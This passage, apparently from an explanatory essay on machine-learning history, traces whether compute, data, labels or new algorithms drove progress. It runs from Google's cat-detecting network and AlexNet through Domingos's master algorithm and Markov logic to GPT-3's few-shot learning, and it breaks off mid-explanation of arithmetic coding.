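The last figure beat every published result, including those of deeper networks. Coates, Lee and Ng concluded that the number of features and how densely they sampled the picture could matter as much as the learning algorithm. Computing the features at every second pixel instead of every pixel lowered accuracy by at least 3 percentage points. A faster computer can handle more features and denser sampling, and a simple algorithm leaves more computing time for both.

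The table also gives evidence that method can matter more than size. Going from 1,600 to 4,000 features added 1.7 points, while changing the formula that turned distances into features added 9.3 points without adding features. Labels still mattered a great deal. On a similar task with a large unlabelled collection but only 100 labelled pictures per class, the method scored 51.5 per cent. Coates and Ng, in *Selecting Receptive Fields in Deep Networks*, later raised this to 60.1 per cent with several layers. They needed a new way of choosing which features to connect, because the number of parameters in such networks can grow with the square of the number of features.

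### The network that found cats

In 2012, Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google tested the hardware explanation on a far larger scale in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*. They noted that networks trained without labels had so far mostly learned simple features such as edges and blobs. They suspected this was partly because researchers shrank their images, datasets and networks to keep training times practical, so they enlarged all three. They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, at 200 by 200 pixels instead of the usual 32 by 32. Their network had 1 billion connections, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million.

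The network was a sparse autoencoder with three identical stages of three layers each. The first layer of a stage looked for patterns in small regions. The second pooled neighbouring features, by adding up their squares and taking the square root, so that a pattern still registered if it moved slightly. The third evened out local brightness and contrast. Each stage minimised

squared error of the reconstruction + 0.1 × total output of the pooled features

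summed over the training images. One copy of the network was so big that it filled 169 machines. The team ran five copies on different parts of the data, and central servers combined their updates. Altogether, training occupied 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores for three days.

Le and colleagues tested whether any unit in the network had become a face detector, using 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces. For each unit they tried 20 thresholds, counted an image as a face whenever the unit's output was above the threshold, and recorded the best accuracy. The best unit was right for 81.7 per cent of the images, compared with 64.8 per cent for always answering "no face". They ran the same test for human bodies and cats, with the same share of positive images. The best unit for bodies scored 76.7 per cent, and the famous cat detector scored 74.8 per cent, only 10 points better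 than always answering "no cat".

Choosing the best of many units by their test scores inflates the result for any network, but the team's controls address most of this concern. Before training, the best unit in the network scored only 67.0 per cent on faces. The best of 100,000 random patches from the training images, used as a simple template, scored 74 per cent. When the team used a standard face-detection program to remove pictures with faces from the training data, the best unit's score fell to 72.5 per cent, so the network had learned about faces from the faces in that data. The face unit also kept responding when faces changed in size or turned sideways. The team still needed labels to find this unit, because training did not indicate which unit responded to faces.

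### What the unlabelled pictures added

The more practical test used ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Le and colleagues first trained the network without labels on pictures from YouTube and ImageNet, then fine-tuned it with ImageNet's labels. As a control, they trained the same network from random starting values with the labels alone.

| Accuracy on ImageNet | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
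|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Google's network, labels only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Google's network, unlabelled stage first | 19.2% | 15.8% |

The network reached 15.8 per cent accuracy on 22,000 categories, 70 per cent better than the previous record. Random guessing scores below 0.005 per cent. In *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Google's announcement of the work, Dean and Ng (2012) credited this improvement to the vast amount of unlabelled data on the web. But in the control, which used labels alone, the network already beat the old record by 4.3 percentage points. The unlabelled stage added another 2.2, about a third of the total gain. It mattered more on 10,000 categories, where the network would have fallen just short of the record without it. These differences may overstate what the unlabelled pictures contributed, since the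 networks that had the extra stage also had more training.

People close to the project drew different lessons. In Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a Google employee wrote that raw computation had become the main limit on machine learning, whereas for the previous twenty years nobody would have known what to do with a machine a million times faster. The employee still expected that a data centre from 2050 would not solve the problem immediately, because so many algorithms were missing. Ng put more weight on the missing algorithms, although he had been drawn to the field partly by the hypothesis that the brain uses a single learning algorithm. He told The New York Times' *How Many Computers to Identify a Cat? 16,000* (2012) that it would be fantastic if running current algorithms on a bigger scale were enough, but his gut feeling was that "we still don't quite have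 the right algorithm yet".

David Bader, a computing specialist at Georgia Tech, gave a more optimistic forecast in the same article, as reprinted in the Taipei Times (2012). He thought that modelling the full human visual cortex might be within reach before the end of the decade. The Google team estimated that the visual cortex was a million times larger than their network.

### The same experiment with cheaper machines and a bigger network

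A year later a Stanford group that included Ng repeated the experiment on GPUs. Coates, Huval and colleagues (2013) reported in *Deep learning with COTS HPC systems* that they could train networks with over a billion parameters in a couple of days on three machines, each with four gaming GPUs. The Register (2013), citing Wired, put the cost of Google's equipment at about $1 million and that of the GPU system at about $20,000. The cheaper system needed very fast links between machines, and the group had to rearrange the neural network's connections into blocks that GPUs could process efficiently.

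With 16 such machines, Coates and colleagues could also train a network of 11 billion parameters on the same 10 million pictures. They ran the same kind of test as Google.

| Accuracy of the best unit | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with random parameters | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| 1.8 billion parameters | 88.2% | 80.2% | 73.0% |
| 11 billion parameters | 86.5% | 74.5% | 69.4% |

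The bigger network was worse at all three. Because the data was the same and the algorithm essentially the same, this was close to a direct test of the strict claim that compute is enough by itself, and here the claim failed. The test was limited, though, because the group trained few networks and did not adjust the pooling to suit the larger one, and because a single unit's score is weak evidence of how useful a whole network would be after fine-tuning. Some tuning and a change to the units improved the numbers slightly. The group wrote that networks of this size might need new algorithms, and hoped that cheap equipment would help others find them.

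### How labels won

By then a network trained entirely with labels had overtaken all of this work. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) described the network, later known as AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It had 60 million parameters, and they trained it for five to six days on two gaming GPUs, using 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories that people recruited online had labelled.

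In that year's ImageNet competition, a program could make five guesses for each photograph and failed if none was right. The AlexNet team's entry failed on 15.3 per cent of the photographs and the runner-up on 26.2 per cent. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger labelled collection. A single network failed on about 18 per cent, still far below the runner-up's rate.

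Both teams also reported results for the version of ImageNet with about 10,000 categories, which allows a closer comparison between AlexNet and Google's network. A slightly extended AlexNet was right on its first guess 32.6 per cent of the time, against 19.2 per cent for Google's network. AlexNet had less than a tenth as many parameters, ran on two chips instead of 16,000 processor cores, and used no unlabelled pictures.

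Much of the difference came from design. AlexNet was a convolutional network, so it applied the same small filters at every position in the picture. This built in the assumption that a zebra looks much the same on the left of a photograph as on the right, which suited photographs better than the approach of Google's network, which had to learn separate filters for each position. Le and colleagues had chosen separate filters so that the network could learn to ignore other changes besides movement, but this required a great many parameters.

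AlexNet also used two newer techniques in place of unsupervised pretraining. The first was a simpler unit, the rectified linear unit, which outputs zero if its total input is negative and otherwise passes the total on unchanged. The slope of an active unit is exactly 1, so the error signal shrinks less on its way back to the early layers. In one of the team's tests, a network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with conventional units. The second was dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, making it harder for the network to memorise its examples. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton also trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, which multiplied the examples without new labelling.

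Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) left out unsupervised pretraining to keep their experiments simple, but they expected that it would help, especially if networks grew faster than the supply of labels. For ordinary photographs, however, there were already enough labels to train networks without it. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015), in their review *Deep learning*, concluded that unsupervised pretraining had turned out to be necessary only for small datasets. Researchers with few labels also found a better substitute, which was to fine-tune a network already trained on ImageNet's labels.

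*From neural PCA to deep unsupervised learning* (2014) gives another reason the older methods stopped helping. An autoencoder is trained to keep as much information about the picture as possible, while a classifier has to discard everything irrelevant to the label. To reconstruct a photograph of a zebra, a network must record the grass, the sky and the shadows, which leaves little of its capacity for the differences between a zebra and a horse. On this account, the problem was the training task, so a larger network of the same kind would not fix it. Label-free methods became competitive in vision again only from about 2020, mostly with different training tasks.

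AlexNet is good evidence that hardware can make an old idea worth using. Convolutional networks trained by backpropagation dated from the 1980s, but training them on a million photographs required fast GPUs. The labels were just as necessary, so AlexNet is not evidence that more compute would replace them.

### Three hundred million noisy labels

Between 2012 and 2017 networks and GPUs improved rapidly, but most vision researchers kept training on the same million or so ImageNet photographs. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, asked what would happen if the data grew as well. They used an internal Google collection of 300 million images in about 18,000 categories. An algorithm had assigned the labels without any hand labelling, using signals such as the web pages around each image and the behaviour of users, and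 about a fifth of the labels were wrong.

The team trained a standard network design on the collection for about two months on 50 GPUs, then fine-tuned it for other tasks. On a benchmark for locating objects in photographs, a network first trained on ImageNet scored 34.3, and one first trained on the 300 million images scored 36.7. Training on both first raised the score to 37.4. Starting from the 300 million images also raised accuracy on ImageNet itself from 77.5 to 79.2 per cent. Each tenfold increase in the number of images improved performance by roughly the same amount. Larger networks gained more from the extra images than smaller ones.

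This experiment fits the looser version of "hardware alone", in which data grow along with compute. The claim held up in that more of both kept helping, even with carelessly assigned labels. But using about 250 times as many images raised the score on the object benchmark by only 2.4 points, and the networks still only recognised and located things in pictures. The labels were also cheaper to get, because they were a by-product of the web pages.

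### The cake without a recipe

LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, who had done the most to make learning from labelled data work, acknowledged in their 2015 review that supervised learning had overshadowed unsupervised learning. But they expected unsupervised learning to become far more important in the longer term, because people and animals discover most of the structure of the world by observing it, without being told the name of every object. They also expected major progress to come from combining learned features with complex reasoning.

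In March 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol, LeCun wrote on Facebook that if intelligence were a cake, unsupervised learning would be the cake itself, supervised learning the icing and reinforcement learning the cherry. He added that researchers knew how to make the icing and the cherry but not the cake.

At the NIPS machine learning conference that December, he gave rough numbers for the three parts. A reward occasionally gives the learner a few bits of information, a label gives between 10 and 10,000 bits per example, and predicting the missing parts of a video gives millions. This is the argument that Hinton's group had made in 2006, applied to video. The argument counts all the available information, but the useful part may be much smaller, since most of the detail in the small images that Finzi and colleagues studied was effectively random.

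LeCun also explained why predicting video was hard. If a zebra at the zoo might step either left or right, a network that minimises the squared error of each pixel does best by predicting the average of the two outcomes, which is a blur with a faint zebra on either side. A faster computer would produce the same blur sooner. The network needs a way to represent several possible futures without averaging them, and in 2016 LeCun thought the lack of one was among the main obstacles to AI.

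## From 2015: the search for a master algorithm

Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wanted a method that would cover every kind of learning, including the kind for which LeCun had none. In his popular book *The Master Algorithm* (2015), he proposed that a single learning algorithm could derive all knowledge from data, including knowledge that nobody has yet. Somebody would first have to invent the algorithm, so Domingos did not claim that hardware was enough. But once it existed, moving from a narrow system to a general one would mostly take more data.

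Domingos divided machine learning into five schools. Each has a general-purpose learner that can in principle discover knowledge in any field but in practice does some things well and others poorly. In a talk, *The Five Tribes of Machine Learning* (2015), he called for one algorithm that combines the key features of all five.

| School and its roots | Central problem | Method | What it might do at the zoo |
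|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolists (logic, philosophy) | Filling gaps in existing knowledge | Inverse deduction | Note that zebras have hooves and eat grass, and propose the rule that hoofed animals eat grass |
| Connectionists (neuroscience) | Working out which connections caused an error | Backpropagation | Adjust a network slightly after each wrong guess about a photograph |
| Evolutionaries (evolutionary biology) | Finding a good structure for the program | Genetic programming | Breed many photo-sorting programs, keeping and recombining the most accurate |
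| Bayesians (statistics) | Reasoning under uncertainty | Probabilistic inference | Update the probability of each possible cause of a limp as symptoms appear |
| Analogizers (psychology) | Judging which old cases resemble a new one | Support vector machines | Label a new photograph by comparing it with the most informative old ones |

### Markov logic

Domingos's candidate for the combination was based on Markov logic, which Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, had developed to join logic with probability. In ordinary logic, one healthy smoker is enough to make the rule "anyone who smokes gets cancer" false. Worse, a set of rules that contains a contradiction implies every statement whatsoever. Markov logic gives each rule a weight, so that a situation that breaks the rule becomes less probable instead of impossible:

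probability of a situation = (1/Z) × exp(sum over all rules of weight × number of cases in which the rule holds)

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the only rule is the smoking rule, with a weight of 1.5, and the only person is Anna.

| Situation | Does the rule hold? | exp(weight × cases) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna smokes and has cancer | Yes | 4.48 | 31% |
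| Anna smokes and has no cancer | No | 1 | 7% |
| Anna does not smoke and has cancer | Yes | 4.48 | 31% |
| Anna does not smoke and has no cancer | Yes | 4.48 | 31% |

If Anna smokes, her probability of cancer is 4.48/(4.48 + 1), or 82 per cent. Raising the weight pushes this towards 100 per cent, where the rule always holds, as in ordinary logic. A weight of zero makes it 50 per cent. If Anna doesn't smoke, the rule still gives her a 50 per cent chance of cancer, so a realistic model needs more rules, such as one for how common cancer is.

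The rules come from the symbolists and the probabilities from the Bayesians. A computer can learn the weights from a database and can also propose new rules. In the book, Domingos sketched a learner that would find rules by a search modelled on evolution and set their weights by gradient descent.

Richardson and Domingos tried using Markov logic to predict who supervised whom in their own university department. Four volunteers wrote 96 rules, for example that students are not professors, and the rules contradicted each other. The database held 3,380 true facts out of about 4.1 million possible ones.

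The weakness is that computing an exact answer requires a sum over every possible situation. Each additional possible fact doubles the number of situations, so 30 facts allow about a billion. Richardson and Domingos therefore estimated the answers by random sampling. As with Hutter's AIXItl, faster computers alone cannot keep up with this doubling. In a review of *The Master Algorithm*, the blogger danieltakeshi complained that the proposal rested almost entirely on decade-old research, and could not see how to build a real master algorithm from it.

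### Five arguments that one algorithm is enough

Domingos argued from evolution, physics, statistics, computer science and the brain that a universal learner exists. In his SIAM News review, *Machine Learning and the Prospect of a Master Algorithm* (2015), Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, objects that "data", "single", "universal", "learning" and "algorithm" mean different things in different arguments, so the arguments do not support one conclusion.

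Evolution is the nearest thing to an existence proof for a master algorithm. A simple procedure of variation and selection produced every living thing, including human brains, with no teacher. But it took countless organisms and more than three billion years, and it is unclear whether any computer could match that. The genome limits how complicated the genetic instructions specific to human brains can be. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, from *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Michael Nielsen estimates that humans and chimpanzees differ by about 125 million letters of DNA, or 250 million bits. If half of those bits concern the brain, they would fit in about 16 megabytes. That is small for a computer program but much larger than a simple formula, and it leaves out everything that human and chimpanzee brains have in common.

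The argument from physics is that a few short laws govern a huge range of phenomena, so the world has regularities that one learner could exploit. General learners must assume such regularities to escape the no free lunch theorem. But a short law can still be hard to learn from its effects, as rule 30 was for the networks that Finzi and colleagues trained. Domingos guessed that the results of a few hundred key experiments would be enough to derive physics. Davis thought this number was at least a hundred times too low, and added that an algorithm able to derive every scientific theory might produce a long list of separate theories.

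In statistics, Bayes' rule applies to any belief and any evidence, so perhaps one formula underlies all learning. But somebody has to supply the hypotheses, and Solomonoff's solution of including every possible program is uncomputable.

The computer science argument for a master algorithm relies on NP-complete problems, a large family of puzzles in scheduling, routing and design. A fast method for any one of them would yield a fast method for all. Davis thinks these problems are evidence against a master algorithm, because there are probably tens of thousands of different algorithms for solving particular cases, even though every problem in the family can be translated into a single standard one. He seems right about practice, since a specialised method may be much faster than a general one, even if translation guarantees that the general one could work.

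### The ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

Only the argument from the brain has led to a direct experiment. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, looks much the same all over. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle concluded that all its regions run a common algorithm and differ only in what they are connected to. If he was right, a single algorithm already handles sight, hearing and movement.

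Mriganka Sur's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested how much a brain region's input matters. In newborn ferrets, they cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals to the auditory cortex. Fibres from the eyes grew into the thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex developed with visual signals.

Normal visual cortex has cells that respond to lines at a particular angle, arranged in an orderly map. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, found such cells in the rewired auditory cortex, tuned as sharply as those in normal visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two ordinary ferrets showed no such response to visual patterns. But the rewired map was less orderly, with about 1.1 "pinwheels" (points around which cells for all the different angles are arranged) per square millimetre, against 4.5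 in visual cortex. The long-range connections between cells also only partly resembled those in visual cortex.

A companion experiment tested how the animals used these signals. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the researchers rewired only one side of the brain, then trained the ferrets to go left when a light reached the normal side and right when they heard a sound. When a light reached the rewired side, the ferrets went left, so they treated it as a light. Their vision through this pathway was less sharp than normal. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex made them much worse at detecting the light but not at detecting sounds.

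Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, doubt that the auditory cortex took on a new function, because the ferrets only had to notice a light. That does not require cells tuned to the angles of lines, so a general ability to detect signals would have been enough. The original experimenters had themselves suggested that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. Makin and Krakauer's criticism weakens the idea that young cortex can become anything, but it lends some support to the idea of a common algorithm.

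In Open Philanthropy's *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone*, the neuroscientist distinguishes between regions sharing a learning rule and regions sharing a computation. Backpropagation adjusts every part of an artificial network in the same way, yet the parts end up computing very different things. The ferret results fit a shared learning rule that acts on regions with some structure of their own, which would explain the untidy map. Since both regions handle the senses, the experiments provide little evidence about planning or language. Davis also noticed that Domingos was willing to consider a master algorithm that combines the votes of several very different algorithms. A uniform cortex would, if anything, be evidence against that design.

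In response to doubters, Domingos told Inverse that there were reasons for and against the idea of a master algorithm, and that the only way to find out whether he was right was to try. He also rejected the connectionists' belief that backpropagation would solve the whole problem of learning.

### One design for many kinds of data

The connectionists did much better over the next decade than Domingos had expected. In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network for translating text that relies on an operation called attention. The input is a list of items, such as words, each represented by a row of numbers. Attention then works as follows:

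1. For each item, the network multiplies the item's numbers by learned parameters to get three new rows, called the query, the key and the value.
2. To find out how relevant item B is to item A, it multiplies A's query by B's key, number by number, adds up the results, and divides by the square root of the key's length.
3. It turns A's scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total.
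4. It adds up the values of all the items in proportion to these shares, and uses the result to update A.

In "The zebra drank because it was thirsty", suppose "it" scores 2 with "zebra" and 0 with "drank" and "because", ignoring the other words. Since e² is 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, "zebra" gets 7.39/(7.39 + 1 + 1), or 79 per cent, and the other two get just under 11 per cent each. The updated numbers for "it" contain mostly information about the zebra.

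None of these steps is specific to language. The items could also be squares of a photograph, slices of a sound recording or the amino acids of a protein, as long as the network also receives their positions. AlexNet had a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together, whereas a transformer has to learn which items matter to each other. With this weaker inductive bias, a transformer is more general but usually needs more data. It also needs a lot of compute, because doubling the number of items quadruples the number of comparisons. GPUs can make these comparisons in parallel, so the transformer suited the available hardware.

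Transformers soon spread from text to images and sound, and attention became central to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. DeepMind's Perceiver (2021) applied one design to images, sound, video and three-dimensional scans. It reduced the number of comparisons by having a small set of internal items attend to the raw input. Gato (2022), also from DeepMind, went further and used a single set of parameters for 604 tasks, including Atari games, captioning pictures and stacking blocks with a robot arm. It reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of them. Gato learned the games and robot tasks mainly by imitating recordings of skilled players and controllers, so it is better evidence that one network can do many different tasks than that it can discover things for itself.

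Davis objected in 2015 that a master algorithm was unlike anything in machine learning, where researchers mostly handcrafted algorithms for narrow tasks. The objection was fair then, but the transformer has made it out of date.

### Do separately trained networks come to agree?

If one learner could extract all knowledge from any data, we might expect networks trained on different data to represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this is happening. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences are both "shadows" of the same world, and Huh and colleagues think that larger networks trained on more varied tasks recover more of that world. One of their reasons is that fewer internal representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for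 ten, so networks trained on many tasks are less free to differ.

Their test used about a thousand pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, a vision network picked out the ten most similar pictures, and a language network, given only the captions, picked out the ten captions most similar to that picture's caption. If three of the ten captions belonged to pictures the vision network had picked, the score was 0.3. Language networks that predicted text better scored higher when paired with vision networks. In a separate comparison of 78 vision networks, those that could handle more tasks were more alike.

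Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) showed in *Back into Plato's Cave* that vision and language networks agree on broad categories but arrange the details differently. With only 1,024 pictures to choose from, both networks may match a car with another car because nothing is closer. With millions, the vision network can find a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for vision against language fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. The score for vision against language held steady only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1 per cent of the pictures.

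Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) partly restores that trend. With careful, detailed captions, 21 language models' scores on a general-knowledge exam correlated at 0.66 with their agreement with a vision network, but their scores on mathematical word problems showed no significant correlation. This study also used about a thousand pictures at a time, so it does not answer the objection about fine detail.

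Some of the agreement may come from the shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, on another measure of similarity, language models with random parameters were more alike (0.864) than trained ones (0.612). That measure is sensitive to the size of the networks, so the comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that some similarities may not reflect anything the models have learned about the world.

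*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) offers more impressive evidence, because it tests what the representations do. In a text-only model, its researchers found the pattern of internal numbers that most encourages the model to produce a given word. They converted this pattern with a rotation and added it to a second model's internal representation of one region of an image. The second model, which handles both pictures and text, then reported a different object in that region. The two networks therefore seem to share a rough map, good enough to carry some meanings from one to the other.

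### Several methods in one system

A shared design and a rough common map are still not a single algorithm. In current systems, the transformer is only the architecture, which developers train with both pretraining and reinforcement learning. Some systems add search, trying many possible moves or answers and keeping the best. AlphaGo had already combined neural networks, reinforcement learning and search by 2016. People still choose the data and decide what earns a high score.

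Whether such a system counts as a master algorithm depends on what "single" means, as Davis complained. Domingos had expected a combination, so the mixture does not refute him. But backpropagation does nearly all of the system's learning, and the symbolists' rules and the evolutionaries' breeding of programs play a much smaller part than he had planned.

Domingos still wants logic at the centre. Domingos (2025), in *Tensor Logic*, writes that Markov logic suffers from the cost of inference, and proposes a programming language that treats logical rules and neural networks as the same kind of equation. Take the rule that x is z's aunt if x is the sister of some y who is a parent of z. Store the known facts in tables, with a 1 for true and a 0 for false. The rule then becomes

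Aunt[x, z] = step(sum over y of Sister[x, y] × Parent[y, z])

where "step" turns any positive total into 1. If Ann is Bob's sister and Bob is Dan's parent, the product for y = Bob is 1 × 1, so Ann is Dan's aunt. A layer of a neural network also multiplies numbers and adds them up, but its numbers do not have to be 0 or 1. The same notation can therefore express both, and Domingos writes out a whole transformer in about a dozen equations.

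Domingos criticizes language models because they can make things up even at their most cautious setting and their reasoning is hard to inspect. His alternative represents each object as a row of learned numbers, and a setting called temperature controls how freely the program applies conclusions about one object to similar ones. At zero, the program only deduces what follows from its facts and rules. At higher settings, a fact about zebras can count as weak evidence about okapis. He says this reasoning is immune to hallucination at low enough temperatures. That protects against faulty deductions, but a program that starts from false facts will still reach false conclusions.

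So far the evidence for Tensor Logic is modest. *Implementing Tensor Logic* (2026) tested it on a standard database of facts with some links missing. A system scores 1 if it always ranks the right answer first, and 0.33 if it always ranks it third. Tensor Logic scored 0.31, and 0.33 on questions that required chaining facts together. The researchers wanted to check that the framework works, and did not try to match the best existing methods. Tensor Logic is a language for writing learners, so even if it scales up, its users will still have to decide what a program should learn from and which loss it should minimise.

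## From 2017: predicting the next word replaces labels

Between 2017 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI settled on training programs to predict what comes next in ordinary text. The early versions still needed labelled examples for each new task, but by 2020 a few examples typed in before the question were often enough.

### A right answer at every position

A training step begins with a stretch of text (2,048 tokens for GPT-3). At each position, the network receives only the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Backpropagation then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. One page of text supplies hundreds of right answers without anyone labelling it. To generate text, the program picks a token according to its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

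Text also avoids the problem that LeCun had with video. The network can list every possible next token, so if a sentence about a zebra could continue with "left" or "right", it can give each word a probability of 50 per cent. This doesn't work for video, because nobody can list every possible next frame.

Predicting the next word well takes grammar, facts and arithmetic as well as a feel for common phrases. "The zebras behind the lion house" needs a plural verb, "Zebras are native to" needs a fact, and "48 apples and 76 apples make" needs addition. At first, memorising some sums is easier for a network than learning to add. But *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay on GPT-3, argues that a huge collection of text contains too many sums to store, so eventually the simplest accurate predictor is one that does arithmetic.

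### A unit that tracked the mood of reviews

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, one byte (roughly one character) at a time. It was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary, here 4,096 numbers. Training took about a month on four GPUs. They then froze the network and used labelled examples to train a simple classifier on its summaries of other texts.

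The classifier scored 91.8 per cent on a standard test of judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative. The previous record, set by a combination of 30 models, was 90.2 per cent. The classifier needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat that record.

Almost all the useful information was in a single unit. Using that unit alone, 92.3 per cent of longer film reviews were classified correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent using all 4,096 units. The network wrote praise when the researchers fixed the unit at a positive value, and complaints when they fixed it at a negative one. The unit formed without labels, but people needed labels to find it, as with Google's cat detector.

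The network was still narrow. Radford and colleagues deliberately chose training text that resembled their test. On Yelp's reviews of businesses, the method scored 95.2 per cent, slightly below a simple classifier based on common words and phrases. It did poorly at judging how closely related two sentences were in meaning when they described pictures (for example, "A sea turtle is hunting for fish").

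### From labels for every task to none

In 2018 Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, replaced the recurrent network with a transformer and the reviews with more than 7,000 unpublished books. Their system is now called GPT-1. In pretraining, it maximised

sum over all tokens of log P(token | the tokens before it)

which is the same as minimising the loss. For each task, they then trained the whole network further on labelled examples, with one new layer for the answer. This stage maximised

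log P(right label | example) + 0.5 × the pretraining sum for the example's own text

The same network could handle differently structured tasks because the researchers turned each into a single string of text. For example, when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, they joined the two with a dollar sign.

GPT-1 set new records on 9 of 12 tasks, often beating systems designed for a single task. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5 per cent of the time, up from the previous record of 77.6. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, which had only about 2,500 labelled examples, it scored 56.0 per cent, below an earlier system's 61.7.

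For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues wanted to drop the stage of training on labelled data. They pointed out that for a model learning to do tasks in general, each labelled dataset is only one example. Models typically need hundreds or thousands of examples, and that many datasets would be hard to build. But ordinary writing already contains demonstrations of many tasks, and the researchers speculated that a large enough model would learn to perform these tasks because doing so would help it predict the text.

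They trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and voted up. To get a summary, they gave the model an article followed by "TL;DR", which people online often write before a summary. The results were weak:

- On questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 for overlap with human answers, without using any of the test's 127,000 or more training examples. BERT, a Google network that did use labels, scored 89.
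- Its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.
- Translating from French, it scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The best system that had learned without paired translations scored 33.5.
- It answered 4.1 per cent of a set of factual questions correctly.

GPT-2 could therefore attempt many tasks but performed poorly on them. However, Radford and colleagues found that their models could still learn more from the training text, so there was reason to try a larger one.

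### GPT-3 and examples in the prompt

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) kept almost the same design and trained eight models, the largest being GPT-3. Each was trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of sources, while the compute rose about 1,400-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Comparing them therefore comes close to testing the strict claim that more compute is enough when the algorithm and data are fixed.

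For each task, the researchers gave the model a text to continue, called a prompt, which contained an instruction, solved examples or both. If a zookeeper types "zebra: grass, lion: meat, otter:", a likely continuation is "fish". The parameters don't change, but attention lets the model use the examples when it predicts the answer. This is called in-context learning, or few-shot learning when the prompt contains several examples, typically 10 to 100.

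The table shows few-shot accuracy on two tests. In LAMBADA, the model has to supply the last word of a passage, which usually requires understanding the whole passage. TriviaQA consists of quiz questions, which the model had to answer without looking anything up.

| Parameters | LAMBADA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 22.0% | 7.0% |
| 350 million | 40.4% | 16.3% |
| 760 million | 63.2% | 26.5% |
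| 1.3 billion | 57.0% | 32.1% |
| 2.7 billion | 78.1% | 42.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 79.1% | 51.6% |
| 13 billion | 81.3% | 57.5% |
| 175 billion (GPT-3) | 86.4% | 71.2% |

The previous record on LAMBADA was 68.0 per cent. On TriviaQA, a system that had trained on labelled questions and could look up documents scored 68.0. Size also affected how well the models used examples. On LAMBADA, adding examples to the prompt lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 42.7 to 22.0 per cent but raised GPT-3's from 76.2 to 86.4. When the Stanford group enlarged its network in 2013 and kept the data fixed, its results got worse. Enlarging the language model improved results by a large margin, so the strict claim held for this algorithm and this amount of text over the range tested.

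GPT-3 did badly on other tests. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 51 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Brown and colleagues suspected that processing text only from left to right made it harder for the model to compare two sentences. GPT-3 also restored only 0.4 per cent of words spelled backwards, perhaps partly because its input is split into tokens rather than individual letters. It also had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in the fridge.

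GPT-3 could have memorised some of its correct answers, because a bug had left test material in the training text and retraining would have cost too much. About 43 per cent of the LAMBADA passages overlapped with the training text, but GPT-3 still scored 86.0 per cent on the rest, so memorisation explains little of its result. It also got 80 per cent of three-digit additions right, although when researchers searched the training text for the 2,000 problems, written in certain forms, they found only 17. Some of its mistakes, such as failing to carry a 1, also suggest that it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

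It is less clear whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or only recognised tasks it had met in training. It must have learned to translate in training, because a few examples cannot teach a language. But when Brown and colleagues put random punctuation between the letters of words, GPT-3 restored 8 per cent of the words from an instruction alone, 45 per cent after one example and 67 per cent after many. Such puzzles are probably rare in ordinary text, so this looks more like learning from the prompt, although the examples may also have made the instruction clearer.

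### Turning predictions into a smaller file

The lower a model's loss on a text, the fewer bits the text can be compressed into. A method called arithmetic coding does the compression. To encode "Zebras eat grass", it divides the line from 0 to 1 among the possible first words, giving each a stretch whose length equals its probability. It then divides the stretch for "Zebras" among the possible second words in the same way, and so on.

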